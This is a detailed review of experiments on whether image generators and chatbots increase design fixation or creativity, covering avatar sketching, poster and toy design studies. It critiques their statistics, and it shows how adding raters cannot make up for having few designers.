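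A high fixation score means that someone stayed close to an example, which doesn't always make their design worse. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that examples led to more copying and fewer kinds of idea, but that the ideas were more novel. Solutions that copied more also tended to be of higher quality. A single, uncommon example helped most.

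### Sixty people sketch a chatbot

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues recruited 60 people with some experience of visual design, including students of arts, business, engineering and science. Each had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot character that was "kind, loving, caring, and intelligent". Everyone first saw the same example, a boxy robot with 14 features the researchers had marked in advance, such as an antenna, a gripper, a heart and a square body. The researchers captioned it as for reference only and asked for different ideas, but their brief did not forbid copying.

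The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three conditions. All three groups had drawing materials. One had nothing else, one could use Google Image Search, and one could use Midjourney V4, which returned four pictures for each typed request. Each person worked in only one condition, so working in one could not affect their results in another. The participants were mostly new to image generators, and V4, Midjourney's default version in May 2023, is now long out of date. The experiment therefore shows how an early tool affected inexperienced users.

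Two raters counted the example's features in every sketch. Raters who did not know which group had drawn what also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 clusters of similar designs. The researchers then calculated four scores:

- Fixation = features repeated from the example ÷ 14
- Fluency = number of sketches the person drew
- Variety = (clusters containing the person's sketches − 1) ÷ (83 − 1)
- Originality = 1 − (other participants with a sketch in the same cluster ÷ 59)

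Suppose a participant draws five sketches. One is a robot with eyes, a mouth, an antenna, arms, legs and feet, which are six of the 14 features, so its fixation score is 6/14, or 0.43. Her fluency is 5. Her sketches fall into four clusters, so her variety is 3/82, or about 0.04. Three of the other 59 participants also drew something in the robot's cluster, so the robot's originality is 1 − 3/59, or 0.95.

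Her variety score is very low, but a perfect score would require drawing 83 kinds of character in 20 minutes, which nobody could do. With five sketches, the highest possible score is 4/82, or about 0.05, so the score depends heavily on how many sketches a person finishes.

The fixation score can also count features that people didn't copy from the example. Its 14 features include eyes, mouths, arms and legs, so a drawing of a cat or a grandmother earns points too. Jansson and Smith had a group that never saw the example, which showed how often its features turned up anyway. Everyone in this study saw the robot, so we can't tell how much of the score reflects copying. Comparing the three groups is still informative, but looking at pictures could also raise the score simply by encouraging people to draw whole bodies.

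### What the estimates mean

The researchers used Bayesian models, which combine the data with weak starting assumptions to give a probability for every possible effect size. They report 89 percent intervals, each of which has an 89 percent chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

A typical sketch had about 3.3 of the example's 14 features without aid, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. These counts are converted from the fixation model's estimates, which are on a probit scale. Each estimate is a point on the standard normal curve, and the share of the curve below that point is the share of the example's features in a typical sketch. The estimate for the unaided group is −0.71, or 24 percent. Image search adds 0.27, giving −0.44, or 33 percent, and Midjourney adds 0.32, giving −0.39, or 35 percent.

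The table converts the other estimates in a similar way. The last two columns show the probability that each aid makes the score worse than it would be with no aid.

| Measure | No aid | Image search | Midjourney | Chance search is worse | Chance Midjourney is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example's features in a sketch | 24% | 33% | 35% | 98% | 99% |
| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 98% | 76% |
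| Clusters per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 92% | 86% |
| Originality | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 80% | 97% |

The model's estimates imply 217 sketches in total, but the 60 participants drew 277. The model therefore seems to leave out each person's first sketch, so the counts in the table are the model's estimates plus one sketch per person. This correction fits the only group total in the paper, which is 92 sketches from the 20 Midjourney users, or 4.6 each.

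### Which of the headline claims hold up?

According to the abstract, people with AI support fixated more than people with no aid, and they produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim about fixation is well supported when Midjourney is compared with no aid. The interval for Midjourney runs from 0.11 to 0.54. If unaided sketches have 24 percent of the example's features, sketches made with Midjourney would have between 27 and 43 percent.

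The evidence that Midjourney leads people to draw fewer ideas is weak. The estimated effect is −0.21, with an interval from −0.66 to 0.26, which includes zero. The paper calls this a "substantial indication" of a negative effect because the Bayes factor is 3.20. A Bayes factor normally compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, but the ones in this paper match the odds that the effect is negative rather than positive. Odds of 3.2 to 1 equal a probability of 76 percent, which leaves almost a one in four chance that Midjourney leads people to draw more ideas.

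Any real drop in the number of sketches probably came from the time people lost waiting for Midjourney and thinking of prompts. When the researchers adjusted for how long each person spent sketching, the estimate for Midjourney changed from −0.21 to +0.10.

The interval for variety, −0.74 to 0.17, also includes zero. For image search, the paper reports an interval that just excludes zero, but this is inconsistent with its own Bayes factor, which implies a 92 percent chance of a negative effect. The minus sign on the upper limit is probably a mistake.

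Midjourney users' lower originality is more likely to be real, but the difference is tiny. An unaided sketch shared its cluster with sketches by about eight of the other 59 participants, and a Midjourney user's sketch with about ten. The researchers call the effects on originality negligible in the results section but don't say so in the abstract.

Midjourney users drew more sketches than people with image search and covered slightly more clusters, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that AI did worse than image search on all four measures. Their fixation was higher by just 0.05 on the probit scale, and the published standard deviations suggest odds of only about two to one that Midjourney really causes more fixation. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably distinguish between two aids with such similar effects.

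Image search raised fixation almost as much as Midjourney did, so the extra copying may come from looking at pictures of any kind, including the robots that Google returns for "cute robot".

Later accounts tend to omit these qualifications. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper about a design tool, repeats the claim that people had fewer, less varied and less original ideas with a generator than with image search or no aid. *Fixation by Design*, an essay by Song, who teaches design at Harvard, repeats all four findings as comparisons with working without AI. Song also describes students who arrive with an unresolved spatial idea, generate a picture and are still refining it forty minutes later. This is a good description of how fixation might happen, although students can also get stuck on their own drawings.

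Nobody rated whether the sketches would make good chatbot characters, so the experiment provides no evidence about their usefulness. The researchers conclude that in a short task, people should spend their time sketching instead of seeking inspiration from AI. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants many ideas unlike the example, but someone who wants one very good idea might do better with fewer sketches.

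### How the robot got into the prompts

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues think that fixation often began before Midjourney generated any images. The 20 users wrote 117 prompts, which averaged only 3.5 words. Of these, 52 contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 67 contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". Only 39 contained neither. One participant's first prompt was "kind loving caring robot".

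Midjourney then returned what people had asked for. The researchers counted humanoid robots similar to the example in 206 of its 468 pictures. People often drew what they saw, and one said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it". In this account, the example suggests a robot, the person types "robot", and the generator produces more robots to copy.

To check this, the researchers compared each sketch with the pictures its maker had seen just before drawing it. Across 82 sketches, the fixation scores of the sketches and the pictures had a correlation of 0.56. This fits the account, but the pictures may not have influenced the sketches, since a person already set on drawing a robot would both ask for robots and draw one. The paper also doesn't include a matching analysis of what people typed into Google, which might have shown whether prompting leads people back to the example more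 than searching does.

Some participants avoided copying the robot but copied Midjourney's pictures instead, which the researchers call fixation displacement. One typed "goddess", saw pictures of women and drew three similar faces. The sketches scored low on fixation because they had few of the robot's features, yet they closely followed Midjourney's pictures. Not every participant became fixated. Another tried "dragon" and "Einstein bot" before settling on an abstract design that looked nothing like the robot.

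Yang, Ma and Xiao (2025) compared prompting with searching in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of AIGC and Traditional Inspiration Sources*. They asked 12 design students to think aloud while looking for ideas, six with the image-sharing site Pinterest and six with Midjourney. The Pinterest users typed short phrases such as "concept car", moved quickly between subjects and picked out 241 images. The Midjourney users spent longer on their wording, kept refining the same direction and picked out 76. If each prompt takes effort, people have a reason to keep improving their first idea instead of trying another.

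Four of the six Midjourney users complained that the pictures did not match what they had in mind. But some got ideas from the unexpected pictures, though not from those that closely matched the request. The study had no unaided group and was far too small to show which source leads to better designs.

It is hard to predict how newer generators would change the avatar result. If the main problem was short, unimaginative prompts, a system that can discuss the brief and suggest other directions should help. If the main problem was instead that polished pictures hold people's attention, newer systems could make fixation worse.

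### Later comparisons with Pinterest, Midjourney and ChatGPT

*GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education* (Xia, Qi and Jin, 2026) used almost the same three conditions, but with a longer task and no example. It randomly assigned 45 industrial design students to work with no tool, with Pinterest or with Midjourney, 15 in each group. Each student had 160 minutes to design a wooden toy that would exercise older people's thinking skills, and handed in one annotated marker sketch. Ten experts rated the sketches without knowing which group had made them.

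The experts rated the Midjourney and Pinterest groups above the group without tools for originality and effectiveness. The Midjourney group scored highest for originality but lowest for usability and feasibility, where the Pinterest group scored highest. The students without tools mostly drew simple, familiar toys. The Midjourney users borrowed less literally from their pictures than the Pinterest users.

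This experiment and the avatar experiment measured different things, so their results may not conflict even though they look opposite. Xia and colleagues' experts judged how original one finished concept was, while the avatar researchers measured how rare each quick sketch was. The toy designers also had no robot to copy, and they had 160 minutes, so the time they spent on prompts mattered much less. Their ratings look more like those in the advertising experiment, where AI made the work more creative but no more useful. *GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education* reports that the Midjourney users wrote few prompts and relied heavily on single pictures, so people may explore narrowly and still produce an original design.

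The evidence is hard to weigh because the paper shows the ratings only in a chart, and its text gives no averages or p-values. Xia and colleagues say they used a Friedman test, which is meant for repeated ratings by the same people, so they probably compared the ten experts' scores for the three groups. Such a test can show that the experts agreed about these 45 sketches, but not that another 45 students would produce the same pattern.

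*The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type* (Ge and Hou, 2025) measured the kind of copying that the avatar score did not. In the study, 84 environmental design students had to work out how to suggest a vast terracotta army using one warrior and one horse. Half used ChatGPT-4o and half used Midjourney. In each group, some students saw photographs of the statues and others saw abstract paintings based on them. Eight experts rated the ideas from 1 to 7 on measures including how much they repeated features of the AI pictures.

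ChatGPT users averaged 3.84 for repetition, compared with 3.00 for Midjourney users. But they also scored higher for originality (3.69 compared with 2.81) and for the range of their ideas (3.85 compared with 2.70). The abstract paintings also raised both repetition and originality. People who copy more from AI pictures can therefore also produce more original work, at least when the comparison is between two AI tools. The higher scores could come from ChatGPT suggesting better ideas.

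Ge and Hou conclude that AI tools can enhance design creativity, but their experiment can't show this because every student used AI. They also attribute the difference to ChatGPT working from text and Midjourney from images. But the products differ in many other ways, and Midjourney also accepts text, as the avatar experiment shows.

*Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers’ cognitive load* (2026) compared designing with AI support, with selected images, and alongside another designer. Nobody designed alone. While people were looking for ideas, novelty ratings only tended to be higher with AI. When they developed their concepts, AI helped with novelty and detail, while selected images helped them solve the problem.

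The avatar task covered only rough sketching. According to *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, fixation can also hinder designers later, when they carry out and refine an idea.

### Changing the interface

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce fixation. A tool could mix unexpected ideas into people's prompts, remind them to consider alternatives, or show rough and partly finished pictures instead of polished ones. The last suggestion draws on earlier research in which partial photographs led to less fixation than complete ones.

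*Inkspire* builds on some of these ideas by combining three remedies: analogies that suggest new directions, sketches that guide the generator, and rougher AI pictures. A rough picture leaves more for the designer to decide, and a designer who can sketch a shape doesn't have to describe it using words from the brief.

In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Chao Wen and colleagues tested HAICo, which separates exploring ideas from refining images. A user who wants a poster about spending less time on phones first sees a grid of idea cards, each with a title, a small picture and a short description. HAICo prompts its language model to look for connections in distant subjects such as mythology, history and internet jokes. The user can edit the cards, add their own or ask for more, and HAICo makes a full-size image only after the user chooses a card. To refine an image, the user describes a change and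 picks from menus of ways to make it.

Twenty-four people with no formal training in art or design made images for one poster task with HAICo and for another with ChatGPT. Both systems used the same underlying models. People explored an average of 2.9 distinct ideas with HAICo and 2.0 with ChatGPT. Five raters gave the HAICo posters an average of 3.22 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.41 for the ChatGPT posters. Each person's HAICo posters also differed more from one another than their ChatGPT posters did. Usefulness did not differ significantly.

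The raters did not know which system had made each poster, but four of the five had used both systems as participants in the study, so they may have recognised HAICo's style. Using HAICo first also probably affected how some participants used ChatGPT, since a few then asked it to brainstorm before making an image. If this improved their ChatGPT posters, the study underestimates HAICo's advantage.

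Wen and colleagues did not measure fixation directly, and nobody made a poster without AI. The study also leaves unclear how much of the extra novelty came from the users. When the researchers later ran the same 24 opening requests through the language model without users, the instruction to draw on distant subjects alone made its ideas more varied. Two participants said they felt they were choosing among the system's ideas instead of coming up with their own. Comparing the participants' posters with ones HAICo made by itself, from ideas it picked, would show whether the users added anything.

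## Posters made in two stages by novices and professionals

The avatar experiment stopped at rough sketches, so it couldn't show whether an image generator helps more when people are looking for ideas or when they are turning one into a finished design. Jinghui Hou and four colleagues separated these stages in the two experiments of *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*. In the idea stage, designers thought of possibilities, considered styles and colours, and sketched preliminary concepts. In the execution stage, they developed their preferred idea into a finished design.

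### Four groups of designers

Hou and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups:

- Ideas only: an image generator in the idea stage, but not in execution.
- Execution only: an image generator in execution, but not in the idea stage.
- AI throughout: an image generator in both stages.
- No AI: no image generator in either stage.

Each person made one design under one of these arrangements, so nobody carried ideas from an earlier AI session into a solo one. Comparing the four groups also gives two estimates of what AI adds in execution, one from people who had used it for ideas and one from people who had not.

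Study 1 involved 192 students at a university known for its design courses. The researchers call the 84 design majors experts. The other 108, the novices, studied subjects such as communication and marketing. The experts were still students, but without AI they made more novel and more complex posters than the novices. The task was to promote a small rural county in southeast China, and everyone first saw photographs, news articles and examples of poster ideas. The AI tool was an early version of Stable Diffusion.

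Study 2 involved 120 working designers, 30 in each group. They entered a real competition to advertise a farm product from a low-income area. Those with AI used Midjourney V6.1, a much better image model than the one the students had.

In each study, three design professionals rated the work from both stages for novelty, relevance and complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Relevance, meaning how well a design suits its purpose and audience, is the closest of the three to usefulness. The studies did not measure visits to the county or sales of the product.

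### Large gains in the idea stage

The table shows how much higher each group scored than the no-AI group at the end of the idea stage. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Students, ideas only | Students, AI throughout | Professionals, ideas only | Professionals, AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.32 | 0.83 | 2.71 | 2.64 |
| Relevance | 0.27 | 0.41 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
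| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.04 | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| Extra minutes | 7.6 | 4.4 | 12.0 | 12.6 |

Design majors and other students gained about equally. Both groups also tried more ideas with AI (2.9 instead of 1.9 for design majors, and 2.3 instead of 1.6 for the others), though nearly everyone took just one idea into the execution stage.

There is no clear sign that the newer image model, which the professionals used, increased novelty more than the older one. The professionals' gain was two or three times as large as the students' in raw points, but the students' scores were bunched near the bottom of the scale. The published averages imply that the students' early work scored about 1.3 out of 7 without AI and 2.2 with it, while the professionals' scored about 2.5 and 5.2. Measured in standard deviations within groups, the gains were all very large, at roughly 2.0 and 1.3 for the two student groups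 and 1.8 for both professional groups.

Hou and colleagues describe the extra time as a slight drawback. Students without AI spent only about six minutes on ideas, and AI users took roughly twice as long, so some of the gain may have come from spending longer on the task.

During the idea stage of Study 1, the ideas-only group and the AI-throughout group did the same thing with the same tool, yet their gains in novelty differed by 0.48 points. That is about three and a half standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. Hou and colleagues suggest that students who expected to have AI later may have used it less at first. The shorter time they spent fits this explanation. They dealt with the problem in Study 2, where the two groups scored almost the same.

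### How much of the lead survived execution?

A finished poster's score reflects both the idea and execution stages. To isolate the execution stage, Hou and colleagues subtracted the score of each person's idea-stage sketch from the score of their finished poster and compared these changes across groups.

This works well for comparing the execution-only group with the no-AI group, because neither had used AI yet and both started with about the same score. It works less well for people who used AI for ideas, since they started far ahead. The next table compares each group's novelty with the no-AI group's at each step.

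| Group | After ideas | Change during execution | Finished design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, ideas only | 1.32 | −0.32 | 1.00 |
| Students, execution only | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Students, AI throughout | 0.83 | −0.07 | 0.76 |
| Professionals, ideas only | 2.71 | −1.08 | 1.63 |
| Professionals, execution only | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Professionals, AI throughout | 2.64 | −1.05 | 1.59 |

The last column is the sum of the other two. For the students, this sum matches Hou and colleagues' separate analysis of the finished posters. They published the professionals' final scores only as a chart, but the professionals' sum should also match if they used the same control variables.

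The professionals who used AI only for ideas therefore lost 1.08 points of their lead in execution and kept about 1.6. The remaining lead is the sum of two estimates, so its standard error is at most the sum of their standard errors, 0.76. The lead is therefore more than two standard errors from zero.

Their designs improved by about 0.3 points on average, while the no-AI group's improved by about 1.4, and the figure of −1.08 is the difference between these gains. The ideas-only group had no AI during execution, so using AI at that stage can't have caused the lead to shrink.

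A ceiling effect probably explains some of it. If the ideas-only group had also improved by 1.4 points, its average would have been about 6.6 out of 7, almost as high as the best score any single design received in the idea stage (6.67). A ceiling effect can't explain the smaller drop among the students, because their finished posters averaged only about 2.5, but that drop could be due to chance.

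Regression to the mean is a less convincing explanation for the drop. A designer who gets a high rating by luck the first time will usually score lower the next time, but a random group of 30 also contains people with unluckily low ratings. Luck would have to have raised the whole group's average, and also raised the AI-throughout group's average by nearly the same amount.

The no-AI group also had more left to do. Someone who ends the idea stage with a pencil sketch can still add colour, lighting and detail, which a generated image already has. The results by expertise fit this account. Among students outside design, the ideas-only group kept its full lead of 1.3 points. Among design majors, the lead fell from 1.3 to about 0.6, perhaps because those without AI had the skill to catch up. The difference between the two kinds of student is only suggestive, at −0.67 with a standard error of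 0.41.

The design majors' remaining lead is also uncertain. Hou and colleagues call it significant, but the estimate in their separate analysis is 0.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.2, which includes zero.

The finished posters of students who had AI for ideas scored 0.26 points higher in relevance than those of the no-AI group, but the difference is not statistically significant. The advertising experiment by Fu and colleagues similarly found that AI raised creativity but not usefulness. Among professionals, the AI group kept a lead of about 1.0 point in relevance, so AI may have made their designs more useful as well as more novel.

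### Did experts gain less from AI in execution?

The "double-edged" claim is that AI helps everyone find ideas but helps only novices carry them out. The evidence comes mainly from comparing the execution-only group with the no-AI group. The table shows how much more the execution-only group's designs improved between the two stages, and how much longer execution took.

| Outcome | Students outside design | Design majors | Professionals |
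|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Complexity | 1.01 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Extra minutes | 1.0 | 13.2 | 14.6 |

The students outside design gained significantly on all three ratings and took hardly any longer. Design majors and professionals took significantly longer, but their ratings did not change significantly.

But the claim needs a direct comparison of the two groups, which the interaction gives by subtracting the novices' gain from the design majors' gain. For novelty, the interaction is −0.38 with a standard error of 0.41, so the true difference could be anywhere from 1.2 points in the novices' favour to 0.4 points in the design majors' favour. The evidence for a difference is stronger for complexity, where the interaction was −0.80 with a standard error of 0.38, and for time, where AI slowed the design majors by 12 minutes more than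 it slowed the novices.

The professionals' result is even less favourable to the claim about novelty. Their estimated gain was 0.60, almost the same as the novices' 0.62, but it wasn't statistically significant because its standard error was 0.37, compared with 0.27 for the novices. The interval runs from −0.1 to 1.3, so it includes both no effect and a gain twice as large as the novices'. Study 2 had no novices, so it can't show whether professionals benefit less than novices.

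Hou and colleagues predicted that using AI in execution would not make experts more creative, and treated the non-significant results as support. But neither experiment ruled out gains large enough to matter.

Professionals who used AI throughout scored just 0.03 points higher on novelty than those who used it only for ideas. This second estimate suggests that a professional who already has an AI-generated idea gets little more from AI, although the ceiling may have hidden a benefit. Averaging the two estimates gives a gain of about 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.8.

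The slowdown is the firmer finding, since it was large among both design majors and professionals. Design majors took 57 percent longer on execution when they had AI only for that stage. A studio that bills by the hour might reasonably care more about the added time than about half a point or so of novelty.

### Do experts' habits clash with AI?

Hou and colleagues explain the slowdown by expertise fixation, also known as the Einstellung effect, which the psychologist Abraham Luchins described in 1942. People who have solved many problems in one way keep using it even when a better way is available. In chess studies, strong players shown a position with a familiar five-step win often missed an unfamiliar win in three. On this account, designers have a settled order of work, from hand sketch to colour to finished lines, and an image generator disrupts it by producing everything at once.

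To test this, the researchers used the screen recordings to count revisions, meaning elements that a designer added, changed or deleted during execution. Design majors averaged 17.5 revisions in the execution-only group and 12.2 without AI (p = 0.079). Professionals averaged 16.3 in the execution-only group and 13.0 without AI (p = 0.02).

The higher revision counts may only reflect the extra time. With AI, design majors made 44 percent more revisions in 57 percent more time, and professionals made about a quarter more in nearly half again as much time, so both groups revised slightly less often per minute. The extra revisions could have caused the delay, but the counts would be similar if people had spent the extra time writing prompts and waiting for images, and made a few more changes along the way.

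It is also impossible to tell from a high number of revisions why people made them. A designer might change an AI image out of habit or to fix a mangled hand. Walton and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting extra edits with their level-design tool.

The chess comparison also depends on knowing that the unfamiliar solution was better. In the poster task, nobody showed that the AI's way of working was better for experts. If it wasn't, the experts who reworked its images were showing good judgement, not fixation.

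Hou and colleagues also asked the professionals how closely the work had followed their usual routine. Those who used AI in execution reported a larger departure from routine than the no-AI group, while those who used it only for ideas did not. This supports the first half of the explanation, that AI changes how professionals carry out a design, but doesn't show that the change made them slower.

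The students' answers to a question about effort are weaker support than they seem. AI made execution feel easier for novices by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale and harder for design majors by 0.19 points. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the change for design majors was well within the range of chance. The researchers nonetheless report that design majors found execution significantly harder with AI.

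The slowdown may have other causes. People in the execution-only group had already drawn a concept by hand, and then had to get a text-driven generator to reproduce it. A designer with a precise picture in mind may need many attempts, while a novice may accept the first attractive result. Higher standards would then cause the delay, even without fixed habits. Hou's remark that "it can become burdensome to revise what AI made", quoted in Keeya's article *University of Houston Researcher Analyzes How Generative AI Impacts Creativity*, fits either explanation.

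Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) suggest a different way AI can hurt skilled work. In their experiment, 219 professional and student artists each made two illustrations based on passages from novels. The researchers link a drop in quality with AI to a lower return on effort. If working harder improves the result less, people have less reason to try. That can't explain why Hou's experts took longer, but it might explain why the students who expected AI in both stages put less time into their ideas.

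### Experience in a second experiment

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring creativity in human–AI co-creation*, also compared novices with experienced designers, but their data suggest the opposite. They asked 21 second-year design students and 21 designers with more than three years of work experience to create characters on the theme "Mechanical Beings of a Future World". Everyone had 48 hours with search engines, Pinterest and ordinary design software, then another 48 hours on the same task with ChatGPT, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Three experts rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing how the designers had made them.

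The students' average novelty score rose from 1.87 to 3.43, a gain of 1.56. The experienced designers' average rose from about 2.36 to 4.19, a gain of about 1.83. Their lead over the students grew from about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that novelty rose less among the experienced designers, and conclude that working with AI seems to narrow the gap.

The paper makes a similar mistake about the number of designs, describing a larger increase for novices. Experienced designers went from 2.4 designs each to 4.8 and students from about 1.5 to 3.1, so the experienced group added more, and the interaction was significant (p = 0.021). The novices' increase was larger only in percentage terms, and only slightly. For novelty, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.094), so the experiment doesn't establish that experienced designers gain more from AI, but it doesn't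 support the idea that they gain less either.

The overall gains are hard to interpret because everyone worked without AI first, as in the study by Krajcer and colleagues. Gains of more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale are probably too large to come from practice alone, but how much AI contributed is unknown. Practice may also have helped the experienced designers more than the students, which would widen the gap between them without any contribution from AI.

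This experiment can't separate the stages either, since people used AI from the first concept to the final image. In interviews, students said AI helped most at the start, when they had no direction. Experienced designers said they used it to visualise ideas they already had, and one discarded much of its output as "overly ornate".

### ChatGPT, Midjourney or both

*How generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025) describes an experiment with 20 novice designers in four groups of five. One group used ChatGPT, one used Midjourney, one used both and one used neither. Each person had 20 minutes to design a baby chair and another 20 to design a set of musical bricks. Five professional designers rated the 40 designs from 1 to 7.

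The average novelty scores were 3.20 for people working alone, 3.98 with ChatGPT, 4.60 with Midjourney and 4.90 with both. The Midjourney group and the group with both tools scored significantly higher than people working alone. Scores for usability and feasibility did not differ significantly between groups. Each group had five people, so one inventive designer could shift its average substantially, and the order of the three AI groups means little.

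The paper also reports that the AI groups did better overall, but its overall score contains an error. A higher cost rating means that a design would be more expensive to make, which the researchers define as worse. The published overall scores are still plain averages of all five ratings, so a more expensive design scores better overall. If the cost ratings are reversed, all three AI groups average 4.03 and the group working alone averages 3.78. The advantage of using AI falls from between 0.5 and 0.75 points to 0.25.

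The experiment's evidence about stages comes from participants' reports and prompts. Of the 15 participants with AI, 13 said it had helped them generate ideas, and 13 said people had led in selecting and evaluating them. Nearly half of the prompts to ChatGPT were about defining the problem, such as asking what parents need from a baby seat. Participants with Midjourney used it most often to picture ideas. This evidence shows where novices used AI, but AI may not have improved their designs at those stages.

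Hou's experiments provide stronger evidence on this point because the researchers controlled when people could use AI. In the two-stage experiment in *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers’ cognitive load*, AI was also most effective while people were searching for ideas, and they found this work less mentally demanding with AI than with another designer. The differences between kinds of support were smaller once people were developing a concept.

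### Why did poster ideas improve when avatar sketches did not?

In the avatar experiment, people with Midjourney copied more of the example and drew slightly less original sketches than people without it. In the poster experiments, AI raised the novelty of early ideas by a point or more. Both results could be right, because the experiments differed in at least four ways.

The avatar designers had 20 minutes, so the time they spent on prompts left them less time to draw. The poster designers, however, could spend longer on ideas when they had AI, and they did so.

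The example is a less likely explanation. The avatar designers all saw the same robot, but the students in Study 1 also saw example poster ideas, and Wang and colleagues showed their designers sample sketches before each round. Seeing examples evidently doesn't prevent AI users from getting higher novelty ratings. Neither team measured copying, so these AI users may still have copied the examples.

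The difference in scoring probably mattered more. The avatar researchers counted similar sketches, so a robot counted as similar to other robots however strange or beautiful it looked. The poster judges rated how novel each design seemed. If ten people had used AI to make posters of the county's hills under a glowing dragon, the judges might have rated each one highly, but all ten would have scored lower under the avatar researchers' method because they shared the same idea.

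The experiments also seem to have differed in whether AI images counted as the designer's output. The avatar designers had to draw every sketch by hand, so Midjourney could affect their scores only by influencing what they chose to draw. Hou and colleagues do not state exactly what AI users handed in at the end of the idea stage. But AI nearly doubled the complexity of the students' early work, and a few more minutes of hand sketching would be unlikely to do that. So the judges were probably comparing generated pictures with rough drawings, and a detailed picture can make an ordinary idea look new.

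The lead that remained in the finished posters doesn't settle this, because people who had AI only for ideas could have kept the generated picture in their final design. Other experiments give mixed evidence. Krajcer and colleagues had judges concentrate on written descriptions and found no reliable difference between concepts made with and without ChatGPT. But in the experiment by Xia and colleagues, all the toy designers handed in marker sketches, and judges still rated the Midjourney group's the most original. An experimenter could separate the idea from the picture by having one illustrator redraw every concept in the same plain style before the judges see it.

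## What few designers and few designs can show

The judges in the poster experiments may have been comparing generated pictures with rough drawings. Vo (2025) avoided this problem in *“Who” designs better?* by presenting every design as a line sketch, a full-colour rendering, and a 3D model that people could view in a virtual room. The task, taken from a real competition, was to design a light for a children's waiting room. Vo compared AI, a human designer, and a person working with AI, and recruited 246 people to rate the results, but there were only three designs, one for each condition.

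### Three lights and 246 raters

For the AI entry, Vo gave the competition brief to ChatGPT-4, which wrote 73 prompts, and Midjourney turned them into 292 sketches. Vo narrowed these down to 19 and chose the one that was clearest and most feasible to model. Kaedim AI then built the 3D model.

An interior design student made the co-created entry over five weeks as part of a class, drawing on top of Midjourney's pictures and feeding the results back into the tool. A freelancer with no lighting expertise made the human entry, working alone for four weeks and earning $1,200.

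The raters were 120 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and 126 from Prolific, two websites where people do small paid tasks. Each person rated only one light, without knowing who or what had designed it. At each of the three stages, they scored it from 1 to 7 on 55 pairs of opposites, such as "predictable" and "novel". The pairs measured novelty, style and resolution (how logical and useful a design is). Vo discarded 59 percent of the MTurk responses, some because supposedly different workers had submitted the same AI-written answer, and then repeated the experiment on Prolific.

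Average scores ranged from 4.3 to 5.9 on MTurk and from 4.3 to 5.2 on Prolific. The table shows effect sizes for the significant differences between lights. Resolution did not differ significantly at any stage.

| Stage and score | MTurk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch, novelty | AI above student (1.09); freelancer above student (0.8) | AI above student (0.6); freelancer above student (0.6) |
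| Rendering, style | AI above freelancer (0.60) | None |
| Virtual room, novelty | None | Freelancer above AI (0.62); freelancer above student (0.62) |

According to the abstract, the human designer did better on novelty at the sketch and virtual-room stages. But the freelancer's sketch beat the student's but not the AI's, and only the Prolific raters preferred the freelancer's light in the virtual room. *Creativity Rivalry*, Vo's shorter report on the MTurk ratings alone, makes the same claim in its abstract, though those ratings showed no significant differences in the virtual room.

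The ratings do support the conclusion that the student's sketch was less novel than the other two. Both groups of raters found this, so it was probably not a quirk of one website. A hospital choosing between these three sketches could use that information.

Nobody knows what the student would have drawn without Midjourney, so the ratings don't show that using it made this student's sketch less novel, let alone that working with AI makes designers less creative. Vo suggests that the student may have lacked skill at writing prompts, or become attached to a few ideas over five weeks. Another possibility is that this student just had a less novel idea than this freelancer. A different student, or a different choice from Midjourney's 292 sketches, might have reversed the ranking.

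### More raters do not replace more designers

Vo's effect sizes can't be compared with those from experiments with many designers, because they are in units of how much people disagreed about the same light, not how much lights by different designers vary. To learn about designers, a researcher has to count each designer as one independent observation, however many people rate the work.

Suppose that designs by different people in the same condition have a standard deviation of 0.8 points for novelty, and that individual ratings of the same design have a standard deviation of 1.2. The first figure is realistic, since the finished student posters in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* had a standard deviation of about 1.0. If 120 people rate one design, the variance of its average score, as an estimate of the average for all designers in that condition, is:

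0.8² + 1.2²/120 = 0.64 + 0.012 = 0.652

The raters account for only 2 percent of this. A million raters would lower the standard error from 0.81 to 0.80.

With 12 designers and ten ratings of each design, there are still 120 ratings, but the variance falls to 0.64/12 + 0.012 = 0.065, a tenth of what it was.

Comparing two conditions doubles the variance. With one design per condition and 120 raters per design, the standard error of the difference is 1.14 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.2 points either side of the estimate. If the analysis treated the raters as the only source of uncertainty, the interval would extend 0.3 points either side.

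That analysis would often find a difference between two tools that work equally well. Any two designs are likely to differ in novelty, and with enough raters, the analysis would detect that difference and treat it as a difference between the tools. Adding raters makes this error more likely. With 40 raters per design, about 65 percent of such comparisons would be statistically significant, rising to 79 percent with 120 raters.

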